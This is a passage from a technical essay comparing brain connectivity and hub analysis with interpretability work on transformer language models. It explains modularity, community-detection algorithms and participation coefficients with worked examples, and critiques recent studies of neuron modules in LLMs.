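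Measures of influence also differ from anatomy. Benozzo, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *Macroscale coupling between structural and effective connectivity in the mouse brain*, compared tracer data with effective connectivity among 74 regions, which they estimated from recordings of 20 anaesthetised mice. On average, strong fibre connections coincided with strong influence, but some strong connections within higher-order cortex coincided with weaker influence. In the worm, Randi and colleagues found that signals spread differently from what models based on anatomy predict, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

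The choice of graph can also change the modules. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares groups of neurons based on measured signals with groups from a simulation of the wiring. It finds meaningful differences, although the two sets of neurons don't match exactly.

### The closest match for each graph

A weight graph is the closest counterpart to structural connectivity because both exist whether or not a signal is passing. The weight graph is in some ways better, because it has exact values, directions and signs, and no influence in the model bypasses the weights, whereas some of the worm's signals bypass its synapses. But a missing fibre rules out direct influence between two regions, while nearly every pair of neurons in different layers of a transformer has some virtual weight between them. The weights alone also don't determine how information moves between tokens, because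 attention heads compute that separately for each text.

A co-activation graph corresponds to functional connectivity, and the two are often computed with the same formula. The main difference is what produces the activity. Chen and colleagues recorded people at rest, when the brain remains active without a task. A language model has no resting state because it computes nothing until it receives tokens. Its co-activation graph therefore always depends on which texts the analyst chooses, and there is no neutral recording to compare it with. The nodes also differ in scale. When the cortex is divided into 400 regions, each contains many millions of neurons, so a hub in that graph is very different from a single MLP neuron.

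A causal graph corresponds to effective connectivity, but researchers studying a brain may not have recorded every relevant region. Friston and colleagues describe a study of anaesthesia in which a model that included the thalamus, which the researchers hadn't recorded, explained the data better than models of the recorded cortex alone. An analyst with access to a whole neural network can record and change every unit, so hidden units needn't be a problem. However, many patching scores differ from effective connectivity because they measure an edge's effect on the model's answer rather than on the next unit. They also apply only to the prompts tested, whereas dynamic causal modelling usually estimates one set of influences for a whole recording.

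### Costly fibres and free connections

Brains have few of the connections they could have, although the measured share depends on the method. Arnatkevičiūtė and colleagues describe a map of the mouse brain with 213 regions and 6.9% of all possible connections. Another map, based on the same tracing experiments but with 112 larger regions, has 53%. In the worm, a neuron with 45 connections already counts as a hub.

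Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and connections between hubs tend to be longer than others. Hub regions also have the highest metabolism and blood flow at rest, and in mice, connected hubs have similar activity in genes that regulate energy supply. This suggests that hubs and their connections are useful, since animals would otherwise be unlikely to keep parts that need so much space and energy.

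The argument doesn't work for an ordinary transformer. Its units have no positions in space, so no connection is longer than another. Large and small weights need the same amount of memory and computation. Developers often use weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, but the penalty doesn't depend on which units a weight connects. A hub in a transformer may therefore be a by-product of training, like the outlying coordinates that researchers have traced to the Adam optimiser.

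Unweighted degree also cannot identify hubs among the MLP neurons in a layer, because they all have the same number of connections and differ only in the sizes of their weights. In the small GPT-2, for example, each of a layer's 3,072 MLP neurons reads all 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections. Removing weights below a threshold creates differences in degree, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose neuron A has 100 virtual weights of 0.5 and neuron B has 1,000 of 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 gives A a degree of 100 and B a degree of 0, while a threshold of 0.1 gives B ten times A's degree.

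Transformer graphs also differ because the residual stream lets any layer read what any earlier layer wrote, so two neurons in different layers are always one step apart. Measures based on shortest paths, such as the one that made Anchorage stand out among airports, don't work on the full graph because no neuron lies on a shortest path between two others. A module in a transformer doesn't need another unit to pass its output to a later layer, so if a unit does connect two modules strongly, the reason can't be that it saves wiring.

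Attention heads are a partial exception because information can move between tokens only through them. A head can therefore be a real bottleneck. In this respect, heads are more like connector airports than neurons are.

### Influence that runs one way

Friston and colleagues note that coupling between brain regions is largely reciprocal. A hub can affect the regions that send it signals, and those regions can respond. This matters for Bertolero and colleagues' proposal that connector hubs coordinate modules by adjusting the connections among their neighbours.

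A transformer processes each token from the first layer to the last. An MLP neuron in layer 9 of the small GPT-2 can affect layers 10 to 12, but layer 3 has already run. Attention doesn't let layer 9 affect layer 3 at the next token either. When layer 3 processes the next token, its heads read the residual streams of earlier tokens as they were at layer 3, before layer 9 had added anything.

The neuron can reach layer 3 only through the text that the model writes. If the neuron changes which token the model chooses, that token becomes part of the input and passes through every layer. This route doesn't exist while the model is only reading a prompt. It also carries little information at each step. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most 16 bits, while the residual stream holds 768 numbers for every token. But a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning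 can use the route thousands of times.

"Coordinate" therefore has a narrower meaning in a transformer. A unit can receive the outputs of two modules and influence what later layers do with them. It can also change where a later attention head attends, which is fairly close to adjusting a connection between other units. But it can't send a correction back to the neurons that supplied its input for that token. Anyone claiming that a unit coordinates two modules should specify which later units it affects and whether the effect passes through text the model has written.

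### Networks with more brain-like wiring

In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues gave small recurrent networks a wiring cost by assigning their units positions in space and penalising long connections during training. The networks developed modules and other features of brain wiring. This supports the idea that a wiring cost can help produce such structure, but standard language models are trained without one.

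Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, trained sparse networks whose neurons start with few connections, mostly to nearby positions in the previous layer. During training, the method repeatedly removes connections, mostly weak ones, and adds the same number elsewhere. It chooses the new connections by scoring pairs of unconnected neurons based on the three-step paths between them. A pair scores higher if the neurons along those paths connect mostly to one another rather than to other neurons.

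Some sparse networks with 1% of the possible connections classified images better than fully connected ones. Sparse transformers with 5% of the connections beat fully connected ones on two translation tasks, and language models of up to a billion parameters matched or surpassed their dense versions with 30%. Neurons in sparse networks can differ in their number of connections, so unweighted degree becomes meaningful. Sparsity also gives the residual stream a preferred set of axes, because rotating them would fill in the missing connections.

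The resulting graph may still be dense. If each neuron in a model the size of GPT-2 small kept a random 30% of its connections, one neuron's outputs and another's inputs would share about 69 coordinates on average. Nearly every pair in different layers would therefore still have a virtual weight. Even at 5%, about six in seven pairs would share at least one coordinate. Any modules also need careful interpretation because the rule for adding connections favours tightly linked groups. A suitable comparison is an equally sparse network that adds connections at random.

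The Dragon Hatchling is a language model architecture designed from the start as a network of interacting neurons. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, report that it rivals the GPT-2 architecture at the same size and with the same training data, for models of 10 million to a billion parameters. Its connections come from a product of two matrices:

G = D × E

E compresses the activity of all neurons into a short list of numbers, and D expands this list into an input for every neuron. Each entry of G is therefore the connection from one neuron to another, much like a virtual weight.

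Kosowski and colleagues analysed a model with 24 million parameters, 32,768 neurons and a compressed list of 256 numbers. They divided the neurons into four groups and chose the connections within one group of 8,192 as representative. After they removed all connections below 1.2, the level at which strong connections stood out from the noise, 46,820 of about 67 million remained. Neurons had fewer than six outgoing connections on average, but the distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few neurons had far more than the rest.

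The graph also had high modularity, a score for how much more often edges fall within modules than chance would predict. The score stayed nearly constant as Kosowski and colleagues lowered the threshold to include over a million connections, but quickly dropped towards zero for random graphs and products of random matrices. The matrix products are the more useful baseline because they have the same compressed form without any training. In each of five models trained from different starting points, 12 of the 16 blocks of connections had the expected distribution of strengths. The degree figures come from a single block of one model.

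These hubs, like those in a standard transformer, appear only after thresholding, because every neuron has the same number of parameters (768). More importantly, the Dragon Hatchling, unlike a standard transformer, uses the same weights in every layer. Each neuron is therefore the same node in every layer, and its output in one layer can affect the next layer's activity in the neurons that supplied its input. This lets influence run in loops while the model processes a single token, so a hub could coordinate modules more as hubs in the brain do.

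Kosowski and colleagues also show mathematically how a neuron can respond to two sources only when both are active. Suppose each source adds 1 to a neuron that starts at −1.5. One source alone brings it to −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, while both together bring it to 0.5. A neuron that received these inputs from two modules would combine them rather than just relay them. But an ordinary ReLU neuron can also do this, and the degree distribution doesn't show which neurons do.

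### Which conclusions carry over

The best argument for the analogy is that some properties of a network depend on its shape and not on what its parts are made of. In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016), Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues tested this with the wiring of worms, cats, macaques and people. They used a simple model with no biological detail about the neurons, in which influence spreads along every path and fades with distance. They measured how evenly the correlations between nodes were spread between 0 and 1, a score that is low when all nodes act independently or all act alike.

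The real networks scored higher than versions that kept either the hubs or the modules but not both. Removing the connections among the main hubs, which form a rich club, lowered the score by 1.5% to 4.8%, but in the human network 22% of random removals lowered it further. The study supports the view that hubs and modules together make varied activity possible, which could in principle apply to artificial networks. But signals in the model can travel around loops, which they can't do within a token's pass through a transformer. Zamora-López and colleagues also caution that a high score doesn't mean a network is good at integrating information.

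The graph measures used on brain networks also apply to artificial ones, as long as the edges are meaningful and the analyst accounts for depth. In both, a node's position can suggest what to test. Arnatkevičiūtė and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating more central brain regions had larger effects on the networks connected to them. This is a good reason to ablate a model's most central units first and compare them with less central units in the same layer.

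In standard transformers, we can't infer that a hub must be useful from the resources it uses, or assume that modules need a connector to reach each other. Claims based on functional connectivity need particular care because correlated brain regions can often influence each other, while neurons in the same transformer layer can't do so during a single token's forward pass.

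## Finding the modules

We can count a unit's edges without knowing the modules, but we need to know the module boundaries to tell whether it is a connector hub. There is often more than one reasonable way to draw those boundaries.

Suppose a small model has twelve attention heads, named A1 to A4, B1 to B4 and C1 to C4. Every pair of heads with the same letter shares an edge, which gives six edges per letter. Three more edges join A1 to B1, A1 to C1 and B1 to C1, so the graph has 21 edges. A1, B1 and C1 have degree 5, and the other nine heads have degree 3.

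If each letter is a module, A1 has three edges inside its module and one to each of the other modules, so it is a connector. With the same edges but all twelve heads in one module, A1 has no edges to other modules and the graph has no connectors.

### Scoring a division

The most common score for a division is modularity, or Q. It compares the share of edges inside modules with the share we would expect if nodes with the same degrees had random links:

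Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the modules. The graph has m edges, L of them lie inside the module, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes. In a weighted graph, edge weights replace the counts. Each letter in the example has L = 6 and d = 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14, so

Q = 3 × [6/21 − (14/42)²] = 3 × (0.286 − 0.111) ≈ 0.52

Other divisions of the same graph score lower:

| Division | Q | A1's edges inside its module | A1's edges to other modules |
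|---|---|---|---|
| Three modules: A, B and C | 0.52 | 3 | 2 |
| A1 moved from A to B | 0.40 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B joined, C separate | 0.35 | 4 | 1 |
| A1, B1 and C1 together, the rest of each letter separate | 0.31 | 2 | 3 |
| All twelve heads together | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Searching for the highest Q gives a positive value even in most random graphs, so the analyst has to compare the result with the highest Q found in randomised networks.

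Graphs with layers need another correction. The random links in the formula can join any two nodes, but in a weight graph or a causal graph, units in the same layer can't have an edge between them. Each such pair counts against putting both units in the same module, so the search tends to split a layer's units among different modules. Setting the expected number of edges to zero for these pairs removes the bias.

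### Four ways to search

Twelve heads can be divided into modules in more than four million ways, so no algorithm can check every division of a large graph. Louvain starts with each node in its own module and moves one node at a time to the neighbouring module that raises Q the most. In the example, Q would rise by 0.031 if A1 joined A2 but only by 0.019 if it joined B1, so A1 joins A2. When no move raises Q, Louvain turns each module into a single node and repeats the process with these larger nodes.

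Louvain sometimes leaves a module in disconnected pieces because the node that held it together has moved to another module. Leiden, a later version, checks for this and splits such modules before continuing. This matters for a hub search because a node that holds groups together is the kind we are looking for.

Instead of Q, Infomap uses a random walk along the graph's edges and looks for the division into modules that gives the shortest description of the walk. Different modules can use the same short names for their nodes, as cities reuse street names, but the description must also record every move between modules. In the twelve-head graph, the walker stays within the same letter on six steps out of seven, so the three letters make a good division. In a directed graph of a transformer, the walker gets stuck in the last layer, so the analyst has to send it back to an earlier node. The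 modules Infomap finds depend partly on how the analyst does this.

Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that represents the graph to give each node coordinates, so that strongly linked nodes lie close together. A standard clustering method then groups the nodes by their coordinates. The analyst usually chooses the number of groups in advance, and the method returns that many whether or not the graph has that many modules.

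Some methods designed for language models also fix the number of modules. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and texts into modules, each containing neurons and the texts on which they are most active. Their method puts every neuron in exactly one module and favours modules of similar size. Separate modules are therefore an assumption of the method rather than a finding. Its score can't be used to choose the number of modules either, because it favours large ones. In the smallest of their three models, the score fell from 31.4 with 5 modules to 4.4 with 20. The method scored much higher than spectral clustering, but it was the only method compared that was designed to maximise this score.

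### Resolution

Most methods have a setting that controls the size of the modules. For modularity, this is the resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the expected share of edges:

Q = Σ [L/m − γ(d/2m)²]

The formula above uses γ = 1. In the twelve-head graph, grouping the heads by letter remains the best division for any γ between about 0.21 and 2.8. Below that range, all the heads merge into one module. Above it, A1, B1 and C1 each form their own single-head module, so all of A1's edges lead outside its module. Even A2, an ordinary head, then has an edge to another module. An analyst can therefore create or remove connectors just by changing γ.

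The result also depends on the size of the whole graph. Joining two modules that share e edges changes Q, at γ = 1, by

e/m − (d₁ × d₂)/(2m²)

A and B share one edge and each has d = 14, so joining them raises Q once the graph has more than 98 edges. A graph of the small GPT-2's 144 heads that keeps 10% of the possible edges has about 1,030 edges. If our twelve heads were part of that graph but had no edges to the rest of it, maximising Q would merge A with B, even though neither had changed.

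Leiden can avoid this by using a different score, the constant Potts model, in which γ sets a minimum density. A and B share 1 of 16 possible edges, so they merge only if γ is below 1/16, however large the rest of the graph is. Choosing γ is still a matter of judgement. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Leiden at six values of γ and pooled the results because they found no single value suited every mechanism.

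### Unstable divisions

Louvain and Leiden visit nodes in random order, so two runs can return different modules with almost the same Q. The usual way to compare two divisions is the adjusted Rand index, which is based on pairs of nodes:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both divisions, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs that are together in each division. Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

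Suppose one run groups the heads by letter into three modules, and another gives the same modules except that A1 is in B. The first division has 18 pairs of heads in the same module, the second has 19, and 15 pairs are together in both. There are 66 pairs in all, so E = 18 × 19/66 ≈ 5.2. M = (18 + 19)/2 = 18.5, and the index is (15 − 5.2)/(18.5 − 5.2) ≈ 0.74.

This agreement seems fairly good, but the only head that moved is one of the three that a hub search is meant to classify. Connectors are especially likely to move because they have edges to several modules. It therefore helps to run the algorithm many times and record how often each pair of units is placed in the same module. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, ran Louvain at several resolutions and combined the results by hierarchical clustering,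 which repeatedly joins the most similar groups. A unit that is a connector in only a few of the runs is a weak hub candidate.

### Graph modules in trained networks

Early work looked for modules in the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied spectral clustering to weight graphs. Trained networks typically divided into groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled. *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such groups had a function, and found groups that mattered more to performance, or responded more consistently to particular inputs, than random sets of neurons. These results made it plausible that weights alone can reveal functional modules, but the networks were mostly image classifiers without a residual stream.

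Shilov and colleagues provide much more direct evidence from a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran it on ten million prompts and estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the predicted next token. For each prompt, they kept the top five neurons in each layer. They drew an edge between two neurons if the pair appeared together on at least five prompts and far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then used the Leiden algorithm to group the neurons into what they call communities, keeping those with up to 128 neurons.

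One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change and rises as they change more. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers instead kept the six neurons and four that are nearly always important, and switched off the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

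The method found thousands of communities, including ones for closing brackets, copying names from earlier in the text, and multiplication. But communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers' contributions on only 3.3%. The rest of the model's work may not divide into small groups of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups. The communities also do much narrower jobs than "language" or "arithmetic", so a neuron that connects two of them could still be working within a single broad skill.

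Shilov and colleagues removed the most obvious candidates for connector hubs from the communities. These were 17 "always on" neurons, each among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They left these neurons switched on when testing whether a community was sufficient. This makes the communities easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the 17 neurons link the communities or just do something required for most predictions.

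### Modules defined by tasks

A functional module is a group of units that serves one kind of task, so its use is known from the start. But the analyst has to choose the tasks and decide which of them belong together.

The most extensive study of this kind is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" is paired with a prompt in which Ali lost.

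The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers, and selected the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains.

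Hierarchical clustering of the tasks by overlap, set to produce four groups, nearly reproduced the four domains (adjusted Rand index 0.78). The result depends on using only the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons mattered. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, replaced their activity with its value from the partner prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. Their breakdown by model gives slightly different averages of 23.5 and 2.7 points. The drops in each domain were:

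| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

About two thirds of the same-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, which includes close variants such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The replacement values also push the model towards the wrong answer, which makes the drops larger. In one model, setting the formal-reasoning neurons to zero instead of using the replacement values lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 6.2 points rather than 32.9, and on tasks in other domains by only 0.7 points.

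The groups might reflect the wording of the tasks rather than how the model solves them, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the small GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but not the others. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. The researchers conclude that the modular structure appears only when a model can solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the difference could be due to its size rather than its ability.

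A more direct check grouped the tasks only by how similar the sentences in their prompts were. This gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neurons, so wording explains some of the structure but probably not all of it. The study is good evidence that large models use partly separate sets of neurons for different kinds of task. It doesn't show that the neurons in each set are strongly connected, because it didn't measure the edges between them.

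### Shared neurons

Han and colleagues label a neuron "Shared" if it is among the top neurons for two or more domains. These neurons sound like connector hubs, and they are more common than expected by chance. The overlap between domains is 3.0%, some 60 times the overlap of about 0.05% expected between two random sets of 0.1% of a model's neurons. This is partly because the important neurons for all the reasoning domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

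However, a neuron can serve two domains without coordinating them. Han and colleagues found the top neurons for each task separately, so a shared neuron could be like the one for chess and Korean, helping with addition on one prompt and emotions on another. It might also do something that both tasks need, such as making the model more confident in its answer. The researchers did not test the shared neurons as a group, and their tasks mostly keep the domains separate.

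A better test would use questions that need two domains at once, such as "Ali thinks the box holds three apples, but it holds five. Ali adds two. How many does Ali expect to find?" The model has to work out what Ali believes and then add. A neuron that coordinates social and formal reasoning should matter more on this question than on a simple sum or question about beliefs.

### Evidence for overlapping organisation

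Other studies suggest that large neural networks are less modular. Bhandari and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills were needed to answer questions from 174 datasets. They then pruned three versions of Llama for each dataset to see which weight matrices kept the most weights. In their graph of matrices, two matrices are strongly linked if the same skills rely on both.

The groups of matrices were linked to distinct mixes of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory and language. Retraining only the matrices linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over retraining the same number of randomly chosen ones, and retraining the whole model worked best.

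This is weaker evidence against modules than it may seem. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains in the same layers. Each weight matrix affects thousands of neurons, so a graph of whole matrices would miss the separation between them. Retraining also shows where a model can learn something new, which need not be where it already performs the task.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines divisions within language by searching for two sets of attention heads. Removing one set should make a model speak like a patient with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and ungrammatical. Removing the other should make it speak like a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. A classifier trained partly on patients' speech guided the search. The two sets typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set, three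 times as many as expected by chance, which suggests that grammar and meaning do not depend on largely separate heads.

The sets' effects also depended on the prompt. A set that produced Broca-like speech in the story of Cinderella still damaged the model's language on other prompts, but rarely in a Broca-like way. Only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts showed the intended type of impairment. The heads therefore don't look like separate modules for grammar and meaning. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that tasks within one domain share many neurons, since both types of impairment concern language.

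*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) explains how a network can be modular even when its functions share neurons. Two functions can use different patterns of activity across the same neurons. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on the difference. Removing either neuron damages both functions, but removing only the sum leaves the second function intact.

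The researchers tested this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a signal with one that requires choosing the stronger of two signals, and scored how well ablation could damage performance on either task while sparing the other. In networks that used the tanh function, removing selected neurons scored 0.00, meaning no separation. Removing patterns found by rotating the axes scored 0.37, and allowing patterns that weren't at right angles raised the score to 0.47.

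In language models, Saha and colleagues found patterns that separated sentence structure from meaning far better than any sorting of individual coordinates. This seems to fit the aphasia results, since the same heads could carry both kinds of information in different patterns. But the researchers tested the patterns by checking which sentences the patterns made similar, and didn't remove them to see what the model could no longer do. They also used the model's hidden state, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary, so we can infer little about MLP neurons from the result.

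If a model's modules are patterns rather than sets of units, many neurons or coordinates will be part of several modules and may look like connectors, as the chess and Korean neuron did.

### Modules of sparse features

Learned features are one way to use such patterns as nodes. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a separate graph of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B for each prompt. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then removed every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treated each connected group of remaining features as a module.

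Some of these modules corresponded to a country, and others to a relation such as "capital city". When the researchers suppressed the module for one country and strengthened the module for another, the model answered as if the question were about the second country in 96% of cases. Changing both the country and the relation worked in 90% of cases. Using only the most influential feature in each module lowered these rates to 83% and 75%, so the other features also contributed.

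The results were much worse for verbs. Switching from one verb to another worked in 48% of cases, and changing both the verb and the task, such as giving its past tense, worked in only 19%. Ablating the verb modules also lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%. The researchers chose which modules represented each concept partly by hand. The prompts were also short, and features active only on the word "China" will correlate strongly across a short prompt, so some modules may just be groups of features that respond to the same word.

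The main drawback of this method for a hub search is that it can't find connectors, because connected pieces have no edges between them. In the twelve-head graph, it would return a single module because A1, B1 and C1 join everything. Removing those three heads would give three separate modules, but it would also remove the only connectors. Deng and colleagues may have done something similar by removing the most frequently active features. In preliminary tests, ablating those features made the model's output incoherent, which shows that they matter but not that they link modules. A hub search should therefore put these features back after finding the modules and measure how their edges are spread across them.

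## Scoring hubs and connector hubs

Once a graph has edges and modules, an analyst can score every unit and examine those that score highest. The highest-scoring units depend on the measure, because each measure suits a different assumption about how signals travel.

### Centrality and flow

Degree and strength include only direct connections, so they suit cases where a node's influence on its immediate neighbors matters most, such as one neuron raising or lowering the input of another.

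A node's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. The measure suits networks where things travel whole and take the quickest route, like passengers changing planes. In the twelve-head graph, every path from A2, A3 or A4 to the eight heads with other letters runs through A1. A1 therefore has a betweenness of 3 × 8 = 24, while A2 has 0.

Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so an edge to a well-connected node counts for more. It suits influence that spreads like a rumour, where each node passes a copy to all its neighbours, which pass it on again, possibly back to the sender. If A2 scores 1 and A1 scores x, the scores of A2's neighbours add up to x + 2, and those of A1's neighbours to 2x + 3. The two sums must have the same ratio as the two scores, so 2x + 3 = x(x + 2), which gives x =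 √3, or about 1.73.

| Measure | A1 | A2 | Flow it suits | Weakness in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 5 | 3 | One direct step | Depends on the threshold for edges |
| Strength (all weights 1) | 5 | 3 | One direct step, with strong edges counting for more | Depends on how the analyst scales the weights |
| Betweenness | 24 | 0 | Whole items on the shortest route | Signals can skip any go-between |
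| Eigenvector centrality | 1.73 | 1 | Copies that spread along every route | Breaks down if edges only run forwards |

Betweenness is a poor fit for most transformer graphs because it counts shortest paths. Removing weak edges creates longer paths through other units, but signals still don't follow the shortest one. Eigenvector centrality has no useful solution in a graph whose edges all run from earlier layers to later ones, because influence can never return to where it started. The influence scores of Ameisen and colleagues, which add up all the paths from one feature to another, are a better choice for such graphs. In a co-activation graph, nothing travels along the edges, so neither betweenness nor eigenvector centrality has its usual meaning.

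Some researchers require a hub to score high on two measures. *Network-Level Structural Abnormalities of Cerebral Cortex in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, for example, counts a brain region as a hub only if its normalised betweenness is above 1.5 and its degree is above average. Two papers that report "hubs" may therefore have used different criteria.

### Hubs within a module

The within-module z-score compares a unit with the other members of its module:

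z = (k − k̄)/σ

Here k is the unit's degree or strength inside the module, k̄ is the average for the module's members, and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a module's five units have within-module strengths of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so the last unit has z = (8 − 4)/2.1 ≈ 1.9.

Guimerà and Amaral counted a node as a hub if its z was at least 2.5. *Reduced integration and improved segregation of functional brain networks in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) uses a cut-off of 1.5 for its 68 brain regions. The unit with z = 1.9 would be a hub under the 2018 cut-off but not under the original one.

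No unit in a module of five can reach a z of 2.5, because the highest possible z in a module of n units is √(n − 1), which is 2 for five units. If the last unit's strength rose from 8 to 40, its z would only rise from 1.9 to 2.0. A module needs at least eight units to contain a hub by the original rule, so the six-neuron community that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" could not contain one.

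*A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks* raises a related objection. The z-score is easiest to interpret if degrees are normally distributed, but in brain networks a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. These nodes raise the standard deviation and so lower the z-scores of other well-connected nodes. Ranking the units within each module avoids this problem.

The z-score also misses A1. All four A heads have three edges inside their module, so the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined. A1's extra edges all leave the module, so it isn't a hub by Guimerà and Amaral's definition, even though no head in the graph has a higher degree.

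### The participation coefficient

The participation coefficient measures how evenly a unit's edges spread over the modules:

P = 1 − Σ (kₛ/k)²

The sum runs over the modules, kₛ is the number of edges from the unit to module s, and k is the total number of its edges. In a weighted graph, strengths replace the counts. A1 has three edges within its own module and one to each of the other two, so P = 1 − (9 + 1 + 1)/25 = 0.56. All of A2's edges stay in its own module, so its P is 0.

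P and degree can rank units in opposite orders. A unit with 12 edges, all in one module, has P = 0, while a unit with 6 edges, two in each of three modules, has P = 1 − 3 × (2/6)² ≈ 0.67.

Guimerà and Amaral's seven roles use different boundaries for hubs and for other nodes, which *Functional switching among dynamic neuronal hub-nodes in the brain* (2021) lists as follows:

| Role | Hubs | Other nodes |
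|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral | – | P below 0.05 |
| Provincial (hubs) or peripheral (others) | P below 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| Connector | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Kinless | above 0.75 | above 0.80 |

The boundaries for hubs are easier to understand as shares of edges. A hub with five sixths of its edges in its own module, and each of the others in a different module, has a P of about 0.30. If half are in its own module, P approaches 0.75 as the number of edges grows. A hub above 0.75 has fewer than half of its edges in any one module, so it doesn't clearly belong to any module.

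A1 is a peripheral node under this scheme because it isn't a hub and its P is below 0.62. But removing A1, B1 and C1 would split the graph into three pieces. It is therefore better to report z and P than only the name of the role.

With M modules, P also can't exceed 1 − 1/M. The maximum is 0.67 with three modules and 0.75 with four, so neither allows a kinless hub. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *Polarity-specific high-level information propagation in neural networks*, met this limit in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, which has few modules. They multiplied P by M/(M − 1), so that a node with edges spread evenly across all modules scores 1. This makes graphs with different numbers of modules easier to compare, but the old boundaries no longer work. For example, A1's score rises to 0.56 × 3/2 = 0.84, which is in the kinless range, although three of its five edges are in its own module.

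The number of edges also limits a unit's score. A unit with k edges can't score above 1 − 1/k, so a unit with two edges can't score above 0.5.

P depends on how a node's edges are distributed across modules. Researchers sometimes describe it as the share of edges that leave the node's module, as in *Tau burden and the functional connectome in Alzheimer’s disease* and *Brain hubs in lesion models* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2017), but two units with the same share can have different values of P. Suppose each unit has 4 of its 12 edges in its own module. P is 0.44 if the other 8 edges are all in one other module, and 0.67 if they are split equally between two. A unit with all its edges in one module other than its own would have P = 0, because the formula doesn't take account of which module the unit belongs to.

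In a directed graph, the analyst should calculate P separately for incoming and outgoing edges. A unit that receives 12 edges from one module and sends 12 to another has P = 0.5 if we count them together, but 0 for its inputs and 0 for its outputs. It may pass signals between modules, but it is not an integrative hub, which needs a high P for its inputs.

### When degree measures module size

In a correlation graph, a unit can have a high degree just because its module is large. If 100 neurons follow the same signal, each has an edge to the other 99, for a total of 4,950 edges. An airport network doesn't have this problem, because every edge needs a separate flight.

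Suppose the same graph also has three small modules of ten neurons each, and one of these neurons correlates with every other neuron in all three. Its degree is 29 and its P is 0.67. It is the only neuron that links modules, but all 100 neurons in the large module have a higher degree. Feature splitting in large dictionaries could even produce such high-degree hubs by accident.

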